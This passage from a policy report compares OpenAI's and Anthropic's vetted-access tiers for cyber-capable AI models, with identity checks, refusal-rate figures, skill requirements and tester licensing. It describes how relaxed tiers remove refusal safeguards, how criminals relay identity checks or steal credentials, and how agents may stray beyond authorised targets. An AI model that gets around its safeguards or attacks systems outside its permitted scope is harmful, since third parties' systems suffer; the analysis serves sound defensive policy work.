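| What stays forbidden | Acting without the owner's permission or beyond it, and passing the access on to customers or outsiders | The same |

Someone without approval can still use the general models for tasks such as reviewing code, with the standard safeguards on.

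An individual who passes every check for Blue gets no relaxed safeguards on most of OpenAI's newest models. Blue users inside a Red-approved company do get them on some of these models, and Shao reports that OpenAI is letting more individual researchers test Astra for defensive work. But OpenAI now takes no individual applications for Red, though in August it described both tiers as available to approved individuals. As the models have become more dangerous, OpenAI has relied less on identity alone and more on affiliation.

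After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users generally also have to turn it on before making a request. These steps should make an employee doing ordinary programming less likely to accidentally run an agent with relaxed safeguards.

OpenAI's rules against cyber abuse also apply to well-meaning users, because they forbid dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization". If the baker's agent strays from the bakery's order pages into the dentist's booking system, the baker has probably broken the rules without intending to. The August 2026 terms for businesses make the customer responsible for everything done with its approved accounts. If a breach of the terms leads an outsider to claim damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limit on the customer's liability doesn't apply. That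 gives a business a financial reason to choose careful operators, even though OpenAI doesn't test them.

OpenAI lets users test other people's systems with explicit permission, but its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* excludes "externally offered security services". A security consultancy that tests its clients' networks may therefore need OpenAI's separate partner programme.

### What the 95% figure measures

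For the August launch, OpenAI tested how its models handled requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several exploits, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI calls the measure a completion rate but describes it as how often a model will respond. A model that refuses a request scores nothing on it, even if it could have done the work well, so the figures measure willingness to respond as well as skill.

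Other tests suggest that willingness explains most of the jump from 2% to 95%, because the differences they found between the models are too mixed to explain it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version of GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits on ExploitGym, but Sol with Blue did better on a harder exploit test with the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. OpenAI's account contradicts the claim in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) that GPT-5.6-Cyber won on every task.

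Blue made so little difference because it removes only the external filters. Sol's own training still makes it refuse the most sensitive requests, and OpenAI's test consists of such requests. Blue probably matters much more for everyday defensive work, as the React example from May suggests.

On OpenAI's figures, an attacker who got through the checks and sent 100 such requests would get about two answers with Blue and 95 with GPT-5.6-Cyber. To keep the number of answered requests the same, Red's checks would have to let through about one forty-eighth as many attackers. The real difference is probably smaller, because a persistent attacker can rephrase a refused request, but Red still needs much more reliable checks than Blue.

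Access to GPT-6 Cyber carries more risk because the model is also more skilled. According to Shao, OpenAI says that it beats the general model Astra on most cyber tasks. Researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That is more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What each identity check proves

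If the baker applies for Blue as an individual, they need a paid plan and have to secure the account before the identity check can start. OpenAI then reviews the result, and passing the check doesn't guarantee approval.

The document check normally starts with a photo of a passport or another government ID. In April, Willison reported that the company Persona processed these photos for OpenAI. A successful check is evidence that the document is genuine and that its holder is an adult, but it doesn't prove that the applicant is the holder, because a thief could photograph a stolen passport.

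Many identity services ask for a live photograph or short video as well as an identity document, though OpenAI's instructions don't mention one. The software compares the face with the document and looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. This links the person to the document only at the time of the check. Criminals can sometimes pass it with faked video or by using a real person they have paid or tricked.

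The provider then records that the account belongs to a verified person, so the baker doesn't need a new passport check at every login. But this record doesn't show who will use the account later.

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a FIDO2 key, a small physical device that follows an industry standard for secure login. The key makes an account harder to take over than a password does, because an attacker can collect a password through a fake login page and use it to log in. When a user registers the key, it creates a secret code that never leaves the device and gives OpenAI a matching public code. At each login, OpenAI sends a new random number, and the key signs it with the secret code. The signature also covers the address of the site that requested it, so a signature collected by a fake page doesn't work on the real site.

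OpenAI also checks signed information about the key's model, and it doesn't accept a login code that the user can copy to another device. Users who lose all their keys need a recovery code and have to wait 48 hours. Support staff can't bypass this, so an attacker can't get in by persuading them to reset someone's login. But the hardware key proves only that someone holds it. The baker could lend the key to a friend, and malicious software on the baker's computer could misuse a session that is already open.

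Applicants register the hardware key before they verify their identity, which leaves another gap. A criminal could register their own key and then trick a stranger into completing the identity check. The account would carry the stranger's name, and its strong login would protect the criminal's access. Anthropic has caught a criminal relaying victims' identity checks in a similar way.

For businesses, Persona checks the company, and OpenAI then runs internal "eligibility and suitability checks", according to its onboarding guide. The August application form also required the applicant to show a government ID. The company then chooses which employees get access, so OpenAI may never verify the person who runs the agent. Red requires single sign-on, so staff log in through the company's central system. In May, OpenAI let organisations attest that this system resisted phishing, whereas individuals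 had to use OpenAI's own secure login.

Someone who steals a customer's API key can use that customer's access. By default, OpenAI accepts connections to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has listed, which makes a stolen key much less useful unless the thief is inside the customer's network.

Monitoring continues after approval, but it can't reliably show whether a target's owner has given permission. It also depends on what OpenAI can see, and some customers have agreements that OpenAI will not retain their data. In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on such agreements. For GPT-6 Cyber, it generally requires these customers to set up additional safety processing.

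OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion. Verifying identity makes removal more effective because a removed customer would need another person's identity to return.

### Documented failures

AI companies have reported networks of fraudulent accounts that used their models on a large scale. These cases, like the registration script Google found, mostly involve ordinary sign-ups, which rarely require a passport, so they are weak evidence about Daybreak's stricter checks. The relayed identity checks Anthropic discovered are more relevant because the documents and people were genuine.

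OpenAI reports that it corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. Their owners had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI doesn't describe the problem or say how many accounts were affected. The problem may have let in people who should have failed verification, or only produced incomplete records.

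OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as one safeguard among several. That is reasonable for Blue, where the model still refuses most of the worst requests, but less reassuring for Red, where GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses few of them. The number of approved users whom OpenAI later removed for abuse would be better evidence of how well the checks work than any of these cases.

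### Whether OpenAI examines skill

The August 2026 business application has sections on the organisation, its contact person, its relationship with OpenAI and its planned use, followed by legal terms. The steps for individuals cover payment, account security and identity. Neither route includes a published test of what the operator can do. (Anthropic asks for some proof of offensive skill in its own access tiers.)

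According to its help pages, OpenAI may ask about an organisation's "cybersecurity capabilities", which is the closest it comes to a skill requirement. An applicant could answer by describing its staff's experience, but also by listing its tools or the size of its security team. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which could favour a skilled researcher or a large security vendor with many customers. The internal suitability review may take skill into account too, but OpenAI publishes no standard for it.

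OpenAI does consider skill when it awards credits for using its models. In the February announcement, it offered $10 million in credits and sought teams with a "proven track record" of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI could have required a similar record for access, but that would have excluded people who are responsible for defending a system and have never published a finding.

The onboarding guide instructs an approved organisation to name who will run its first job and who will review the results, but doesn't specify what either person should know. It then suggests testing access by having the model write and document an exploit for the same React vulnerability on a local test machine. If the exploit works, the settings are correct. This exercise could easily include a small competence test, such as asking the operator what the exploit would have done on a live server and how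 to undo the effects.

OpenAI assumes in its safety advice that the operator can answer such questions. It recommends running agents in isolated environments, testing the boundaries regularly and specifying which systems and actions the owner has authorised. The baker may not know how to do any of this. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Poireault that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". Illumio sells products for dividing up networks, so Goller has a commercial interest in this view, but the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support it.

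OpenAI tries to prevent accidents partly by building safeguards into its tools. In August it began strongly encouraging Daybreak customers to use a mode of Codex that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them and can block destructive ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. If these safeguards work, the operator needs less skill to supervise each step, but somebody still has to set the scope correctly.

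### OpenAI's case for identity checks and wide access

OpenAI wants "clear, objective criteria" for access, and in April it gave identity verification as its main example. It argued that it would be neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants legitimate defenders of every size to have access, and it wants to automate more of the decisions over time.

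The practical argument is strong, since assessing the skill of thousands of applicants would take many experts. The fairness argument is also persuasive. A small hospital's only IT worker may never have competed in a hacking contest or reported a vulnerability. That person could prove their identity and employer but would probably fail a skills test, even though the hospital badly needs better security.

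OpenAI also argues that delay does harm. In its cybersecurity action plan, it expects criminals to adopt whatever tools they can get and concludes that the best response is to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers adapt. Every extra condition on access slows this down. Whether this argument justifies a tier depends on how much the tier would help an attacker who gained access, and Red would help far more than Blue.

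The case for checking identity is much stronger as a way to prevent misuse than accidents, because verifying a beginner's identity doesn't make them more skilled. OpenAI mostly argues about who deserves access and says little about whether the people who get it can use it safely.

The argument from objective criteria is also weaker at the higher tiers, because a review of "suitability" doesn't give as clear a result as a passport check, and OpenAI hasn't published how it weighs the evidence. When an individual fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. A published skills test might be more objective than the current review for Red, if it tested safe operation as well as the ability to break in.

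In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. Helping defenders gain skills, instead of requiring those skills up front, avoids shutting out a hospital's IT worker. Before an administrator can switch on Red, OpenAI could also require a short course on scope, backups and how to stop an agent. That would delay access by hours instead of months, though a course alone can't show that someone would apply it under pressure.

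## Anthropic's access tiers and their proof of offensive skill

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic publishes a list of the evidence of offensive skill that an organisation can submit to get access to a model for penetration testing. It introduced the list in October 2026. In the six months before, Anthropic gave its strongest model mainly to institutions whose software many people depend on, and published no skill requirements for their staff.

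### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It judged that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners that would use the model for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

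Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, bringing the total to roughly 200. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that the new partners included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet security requirements to get access.

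Choosing partners this way gives the model to organisations where finding a flaw protects the most people, but it reveals little about who will operate it. Apple presumably has many security experts and a water utility may have very few, but either could assign the work to a new employee. Inexperience matters less when the operator is scanning a copy of the organisation's own source code, because a mistake is unlikely to damage a live system. But Anthropic also expected partners to use the model for penetration testing, where a mistake could cause such damage.

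The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* notes that this figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and that fewer than half of those surveyed said how many flaws they had patched. The survey doesn't show whether partners with more skilled staff did better or had fewer accidents.

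Verified organisations can still lose control of their access. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some misuse of AI models has involved credentials stolen from business customers.

In June, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities, too many for it to keep choosing partners one at a time.

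### The three tiers

Anthropic already had a second programme, the Cyber Verification Program, for security professionals whose work its safeguards blocked. It had a single level of access and covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. Customers could describe their intended work, and Anthropic reduced the safeguards for those it approved. In September 2026, Anthropic unlocked "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" for one account, according to its approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026).

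On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the general models have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work, and that defenders need more than this. The new programme has three tiers, and all of them include Mythos models. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page:

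| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main uses | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
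| Number of users | No default limit for organisations, one for individuals | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, and API keys that last at most seven days | Login that resists phishing, short-lived API keys, company accounts and devices, controls on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus a central company login and malware protection on managed devices |
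| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require login that resists phishing and will no longer allow long-lived API keys.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Todd reports that real-time filters block actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware, even for users with Red Team Access. These filters can also prevent some accidents, since they respond to the action regardless of the operator's intentions. They would probably not stop an agent from breaking into the wrong company's server, because the tier is meant to allow break-ins.

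Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. The general model's safeguards blocked the first prompt every time. They blocked 46 of 50 trials with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 trials, the same success rate as with no safeguards. OpenAI's tiers have a similar jump between Blue and Red, so both programmes must rely mainly on the second tier's checks to keep attackers away from a capable agent.

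Anthropic relies partly on organisations to attest that they have the required security controls, but it enforces some of the rules itself. In its developer console, for example, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it removes someone. Anthropic also normally keeps records of how members use the models to monitor for misuse, but it exempts some organisations.

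### What a red team has to show

The evidence for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant:

| Applicant | Evidence of ability or experience | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| In-house red team | One of: team members with offensive security certificates, public research or talks, a redacted internal test report | Proof of a security programme, such as an independent audit certificate. The team's name, leader and approximate size. Confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance |
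| Government red team | One of the same three | The same details of the team and the same confirmation |
| Security or penetration-testing firm | One of: a recent credit for finding a vulnerability listed in the CVE catalogue, the right to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, a testing accreditation | None specific to this type |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those four | At least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted work agreement, test report or client reference from the past 12 months | Registration at least a year old, and public information about its testing services |

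(CVE is the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. FIRST is an international association of teams that respond to security incidents.)

In-house teams that run critical infrastructure must also appear in their sector's official registry. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

Only smaller testing firms must have certified staff. Anthropic's examples are the OSCP, GPEN and CREST Registered Tester certificates, which all concern the ability to test systems by attacking them. An in-house team can submit a conference talk or an internal test report instead. Anthropic doesn't publish how many members of an in-house team need a certificate if the team relies on certificates.

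A test report may be the most useful evidence about accidents. It can show how the team defined the scope, what it did when something went wrong and whether it could tell real findings from false ones. But the applicant chooses which report to send and what to redact, so the report will presumably come from a job that went well.

A CVE credit is probably the weakest evidence. AI agents now find many real vulnerabilities, as the reports to curl show, so a firm could earn a credit with an agent and a modest amount of checking. FIRST membership is better evidence of skill in responding to attacks than in carrying them out. A firm could therefore meet this part of the requirements without employing anyone who has passed an exam in penetration testing.

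By default, every access tier covers only work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug-bounty research. A firm with Red Team Access needs a second approval to test its clients' systems, usually as a "managed service". The firm's staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client receives only the finished product. This rule should reduce the number of invalid reports that reach clients, if the reviewers are skilled enough to recognize them. Anthropic asks who will operate the model, but doesn't list proof of that person's skill among the things to prepare.

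### A condition on teams, not operators

After approval, an administrator can add users without a new application. For the two higher tiers, new users must belong to the team named in the original application and meet the tier's security requirements. None of those requirements is about skill. A graduate who joins the team with no penetration testing experience can therefore get the same access as the person whose certificate supported the application.

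Affiliation matters more than personal skill. Independent researchers and bug-bounty hunters can get only Defense Access, whatever certificates they hold. A freelance tester who has registered a company might qualify for more through a CVE credit in the company's name, but would need a second certified tester to use the route for smaller firms.

Assessing teams has advantages. An organisation can supervise its beginners, limit what their accounts can reach and keep running when one expert leaves. Anthropic can also hold an organisation responsible more easily than an individual. But the application doesn't require a certified person to watch an agent while a less skilled colleague runs it, so the supervision that would protect a client may not happen.

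The other two tiers depend even less on proof of skill. Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity or business, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations also attest to the security controls. Todd and Claims Journal both wrote in October that individual researchers needed a record of reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't list one as a requirement in its current instructions, although it tells applicants to make sure any bug-bounty profiles they link to are public.

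For Specialized Access, an organisation has to show that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic then reviews the application in depth with the US government. The review may well consider skill, but Anthropic doesn't publish a requirement for experience with the equipment being tested. The omission is significant because the tier covers power grids, and Duggan described accidents on industrial networks.

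Anthropic also moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access. It had chosen them for Glasswing because an attack on their software would do great damage, so this tier, which has the fewest restrictions, began with members selected on a different basis from later applicants.

Anthropic probably wants the evidence for Red Team Access mainly to confirm what an organisation does. An earlier version of its help page lists several reasons for refusing an applicant: the nature of its work, difficulty verifying that work, the laws it operates under, the customers it serves and the tier it applied for. Anthropic is more cautious, for example, about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Lack of skill is only an indirect reason for refusal, through the stricter requirements of the higher tiers. Anthropic used similar criteria for its older classifier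 exemptions. In May 2025, it said that it vetted users for organisational legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security.

As proof of purpose, the evidence offers some protection against misuse, because a criminal group would find an accreditation in its own name, or a year-old business with clients, harder to produce than a written statement of its plans. Requiring it wouldn't stop someone like the alleged ringleader in the Seoul case, who had carried out simulated attacks for a security company, if such a company added him to its team. Background checks might not stop him either if he had no criminal record.

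The evidence of offensive skill is incomplete protection against accidents. A team can provide it without showing that any member has checked a backup, noticed that an agent had left the permitted scope, or stopped one in time. The required controls on outgoing network traffic may help more, because they can keep an agent away from a stranger's server even when its operator has misunderstood the scope. Anthropic doesn't publish how narrow these controls must be.

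### Illustration: screening 10,000 applicants

A simple example can show how a skill test affects misuse and accidents differently. All of its numbers are invented.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for an agent that can write exploits, and 100 of them are malicious. Identity checks remove 70 of the malicious applicants and 2% of the honest ones. The provider then adds a skill test, which 60% of each group passes.

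| Stage | Malicious | Honest | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After identity checks | 30 | 9,702 | 0.31% |
| After the skill test as well | 18 | 5,821 | 0.31% |

The skill test removes 12 attackers but excludes 3,881 honest defenders, or 323 for each attacker. The malicious share doesn't change because the test removes the same proportion of each group. If attackers were better at hacking than the average applicant and 90% of them passed, 27 would remain and the malicious share would rise to 0.46%. If the test required documents that attackers struggle to forge, fewer attackers would pass and the share would fall, but the documents would then serve as a check on identity or purpose.

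Now consider accidents. Suppose the test perfectly separates skilled people from unskilled ones. Each year, 1% of unskilled honest users cause an accident, compared with 0.2% of skilled ones. Without the test, the expected number of accidents is:

3,881 × 1% + 5,821 × 0.2% ≈ 39 + 12, or about 50 after rounding.

With the test, only skilled users have access, and they cause about 12 accidents a year. The test prevents about 39 accidents a year, so the provider excludes 100 defenders for each accident prevented, 99 of whom wouldn't have caused one that year.

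Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how much damage the accidents do and how much the excluded people's work is worth. If an average accident cost $1 million and each excluded defender would have prevented $10,000 of harm a year, the costs and benefits would be equal. The test would do more harm than good if most accidents resembled a crashed bakery website, but it could easily be justified if they resembled a pipeline shutdown.

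The benefit also depends on two uncertain assumptions: that the test measures the right skill, and that this skill prevents accidents.

| Assumption | Accidents a year without the test | Accidents a year with it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill matters and the test identifies it perfectly | 50 | 12 |
| Skill matters, but the test passes 80% of skilled people and 30% of unskilled ones | 50 | 21 |
| Skill makes no difference, and 0.52% of all users cause an accident | 50 | 30 |

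In the last row, accidents fall from 50 to 30 only because 40% fewer people have the agent. Each remaining user is as likely to cause an accident as before, so the provider could get the same result by choosing users in a lottery. The restriction also excludes 3,881 defenders.

No experiment has tested which row is most accurate, and the accidents at Anthropic and the other organisations can't show this because they involved only skilled staff. Skill probably makes some difference, but a test of attack skill may be a poor measure of the skill that prevents accidents. If so, the 80% and 30% in the second row are optimistic.

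The provider could also teach people instead of excluding them. If a short course halved the accident rate among the 3,881 unskilled users, the expected total would fall from 50 to about 31. This would prevent about half as many accidents as the perfect test, but the defenders could keep working.

### How the real tiers differ from the example

Anthropic's team-level evidence would be less effective than the individual test in the example. Suppose a smaller testing firm gives ten people access, but only its two certified testers are skilled. If the other eight work without supervision, the firm's average accident rate is 0.84% per user, much closer to the rate for beginners than to the 0.2% for experts. Good supervision could lower the rate considerably, and Anthropic could encourage it by asking each team to name a skilled person responsible for every test.

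Anthropic, however, excludes people less completely. An organisation that applies for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. That tier lets it investigate incidents and confirm vulnerabilities but not run most multi-stage attacks, which many defenders may never need to do. Anyone can also use Anthropic's general models, without joining the programme, to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, so the baker could have one examine the website's order pages.

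Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model, and that the risk is much lower if they can receive only a specific output, such as a patch. In August, the company let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. Customers get a list of vulnerabilities and suggested fixes, but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit.

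This restriction reduces both kinds of harm. An attacker gets a less useful tool, and a well-meaning beginner can't accidentally send an agent into someone else's network. It doesn't help people whose job is to attack live systems, because they need the model itself. Users also still need some skill, because a person has to approve every patch, and a beginner may miss a flawed one like those Mierczuk and colleagues found.

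## Licences and certificates for human penetration testers

Governments and industry bodies were vetting penetration testers before AI agents could do the work. Their experience is a good test of the third premise of the case for competence, that a provider can verify an operator's judgement about consequences. Most of these schemes verify that a firm is honest or that a person can break into a computer, rather than verifying that judgement. A few British exams also assess how a candidate plans a test with a client, so part of the judgement can probably be verified.

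### Singapore licenses the seller

Selling penetration tests in Singapore without a licence became an offence after 11 October 2022, according to Wong and Lim's *CNP Update on Licensable Cybersecurity Services*. The Cybersecurity Act sets the maximum penalty at a fine of S$50,000 and two years in prison. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022) gives the original fees as $1,000 for a business and $500 for an individual trading alone. A licensed firm's employees don't need their own licences, according to CSRO, the office that runs the scheme. A business can also attack its own website without a licence, because the rule applies to people who sell the service to others.

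Applicants have to be "fit and proper". Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA consults on licensing framework for cybersecurity service providers under Cybersecurity Act* says that in a firm this applies to the directors, partners and managers. It is mostly a test of character, so a director with no technical experience can pass. Licensed firms must tell the regulator if one of these people goes bankrupt, or if a court convicts them or rules against them in a case involving fraud or dishonesty.

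The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026) sets out the current licence conditions, which require firms to "exercise due care and skill" and to take reasonable steps to make their staff do the same. The conditions include no exam for testers. The regulator can punish incompetence after an accident by suspending or revoking a licence, but it doesn't check for incompetence beforehand.

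Firms have until 31 December 2026 to obtain the Cyber Trust mark, a certificate that covers the security of the people, processes and technology behind their service. The certificate should make it harder for a criminal to steal a client's data from the tester, but it gives little indication of whether the tester will crash the client's server.

Small firms told the agency that the certificate would be a burden and asked for an alternative. The agency agreed to study the idea but kept the requirement. It also refused to accept SOC 2, a common type of security audit, because these audits vary in scope and rigour. An AI company that accepts several kinds of evidence of skill, as Anthropic does, has the same difficulty comparing them.

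The agency's 2026 note gives no figures on accidents, complaints or revoked licences, so it doesn't show whether licensing has made tests safer.

### Britain's CHECK scheme

Under the CHECK scheme, Britain's NCSC approves companies to test public bodies and critical national infrastructure. Unlike Singapore's licence, CHECK has requirements for each tester. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires everyone on a test team to hold a government security clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team leaders need a higher title and a record of satisfactory work with customers.

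Until November 2024, the standard accepted approved exams in place of these titles, but a pass now counts only towards a title. CREST, an industry body that examines testers and accredits their firms, acknowledges that passing one of its exams "merely demonstrates technical competence". Pen Test Partners' *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* says that testers must now also show professionalism, ethical conduct and a commitment to continued learning. CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* gives the deadlines as March 2025 for leaders and March 2026 for members.

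The rules for running a test deal with accidents more directly than the titles do. Before a test, the testing company meets the people responsible for the system and staff who know where the organisation's network ends. It must warn the customer that every test carries some risk, and make sure the customer has a plan to keep operating if something breaks. If a component is too critical to attack, the company must assess it another way, for example by checking its version number against known vulnerabilities. Duggan recommended the same method for industrial networks. During the test, the company must "use all reasonable endeavours to minimise accidental damage".

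Each test also has a named leader, who is qualified in the relevant discipline, is responsible for the team's actions and can be reached by the customer throughout. The team as a whole needs expertise in the technologies it is testing, so a general certificate wouldn't be enough for even an excellent tester of office networks to lead a test of unfamiliar technology. Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access include neither rule.

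Some of these rules would be hard to apply to an AI agent. A CHECK company has to describe its tools to the customer in advance and discuss any additional tool before using it, but an agent may write a new tool every few minutes. The company could ask the customer to approve the agent as a single tool, but the customer would then know much less about what would run on the network.

### What the exams measure

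Anthropic names three certificates as examples of evidence for its Red Team tier: OSCP, from the training company OffSec; GPEN, from the certification body GIAC; and CREST Registered Tester (CRT). The table compares them with two British exams at a more senior level, CREST's Certified Tester exam for infrastructure and The Cyber Scheme's exam for people who want to lead web application tests.

| Exam | Format | How it covers scope and safety |
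|---|---|---|
| OSCP (now OSCP+) | Nearly 24 hours attacking six lab machines, then 24 hours to write a report | No points for either |
| GPEN | 82 questions in 3 hours, with practical tasks on lab systems | Test planning is one of 16 objectives |
| CRT | 2.5 hours attacking a simulated company network and simple web applications | No marks for either, but an earlier multiple-choice exam covers them |
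| CREST Certified Tester | 3 hours of practical work and 3 hours of written work | Part of a two-hour written scenario |
| Cyber Scheme Team Leader | A simulated penetration test | The candidate questions an assessor who plays the client |

To pass the OSCP exam, candidates need 70 points out of 100, which they earn by gaining access to machines and then taking control of them. OffSec gives no points for a machine if the candidate uses a forbidden tool on it, so the exam checks whether people can follow rules. But a candidate who crashes a machine loses only a few minutes, because nobody else uses the network and candidates can restore machines to their original state 24 times, or more if they reset that limit.

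Candidates for CREST's CRT, a practical exam, must first pass a multiple-choice exam. All 160 marks on the CRT are for technical tasks. One sample question, worth five marks, requires the candidate to break into a machine and copy a "trophy" value from a file. In CREST (2024), a syllabus for an older version of both exams, five of the 76 skill areas concern managing a test, including the law, scope and the risk of overloading a system, but the practical exam covered none of these five.

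An exam can also teach habits that are dangerous elsewhere. CREST's *Top Tips CRT* (2023) recommends starting large port and vulnerability scans as soon as the exam begins, because they take a long time. That is sensible in a short exam, but scanning a network like the ones Duggan described in this way could stop a production line.

The senior exams come closer to testing judgement. The written scenario in CREST's Certified Tester exam mainly tests report writing, but it can include planning the scope of a test and explaining the relevant law. Human assessors mark it, and candidates can't make up for a poor result with good practical work. In The Cyber Scheme's *Cyber Scheme Team Leader (CSTL) Web Application*, candidates have up to ten minutes to question the assessor about the scope, and their performance counts towards the result. A candidate could use this time to ask whether any other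 business uses the bakery's server.

Such an interview might be cheaper to run than it sounds. Ten-minute interviews with 10,000 applicants would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one assessor. Booking, training assessors and handling appeals would add a lot to that. The whole exam costs £1,600 plus tax because it involves much more than the interview. An AI company could still afford the interviews for its most dangerous tier, which has far fewer applicants.

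None of these bodies describes a task that requires the candidate to notice something going wrong on a live system and stop it. Even the scoping interview shows only that the candidate knows what to ask. UK Government Security's description of the junior tester role lists an understanding of the risks of testing separately from qualifications such as OSCP, which suggests that employers don't treat the certificate as proof of that understanding.

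### What an agent could do for the candidate

The practical parts of OSCP and the CRT look a lot like the challenges that an agent solved in RAND's retest, so a current agent could presumably earn many of the marks for breaking in, and could also draft the report. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* banned language models from that hacking contest for being "too good" at such challenges. Replacing the candidate with an agent would be harder in a supervised, face-to-face interview.

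Most of the exam bodies have responded by keeping AI out. OffSec bans chatbots from nearly all its exams, on the grounds that using one is like getting help from another person and that candidates would rely on it instead of thinking. It also supervises candidates while they work. CRT candidates can't use their own laptops and have to sit the exam at a test centre.

The Cyber Scheme's entry-level exam, CSTM, combines practical work with a face-to-face interview and a written summary. According to The Cyber Scheme's *CSTM Technical Interview Questions* (2026), candidates have had to do the interview without notes since 1 March 2026, because reliance on AI threatened to make the results meaningless. But The Cyber Scheme publishes all the questions in advance. A candidate could memorise answers written by an AI model, so assessors would need to ask follow-up questions.

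Banning AI preserves the exam as a measure of manual skill, but Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, reports that 69% of penetration-testing providers already use AI. An operator who passed without AI has shown some of the knowledge needed to check an agent's findings, but hasn't shown that they would check them. In Tang and colleagues' hacking contest, even experts ran nearly every command the AI suggested.

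TCM Security, which sells certificates, lets exam candidates use AI if they disclose how they used it and show their own understanding (*AI Tools and Certification Exams*). This policy is closer to real work, but an AI model can also write a convincing disclosure.

OffSec has gone furthest with a newer exam, OSAI, in which candidates attack a simulated company that uses AI systems. OffSec says the exam is "designed to be completed with the active use of AI" and warns that candidates who don't use it will probably struggle. That makes OSAI the best match for the skill of directing an agent, but candidates still earn their points for breaking in and documenting it. The network also includes two machines with no vulnerabilities, which add realism but carry no points. If OffSec declared those machines off limits and deducted points whenever a candidate's agent attacked them, the exam would also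 measure how well candidates control their agents.

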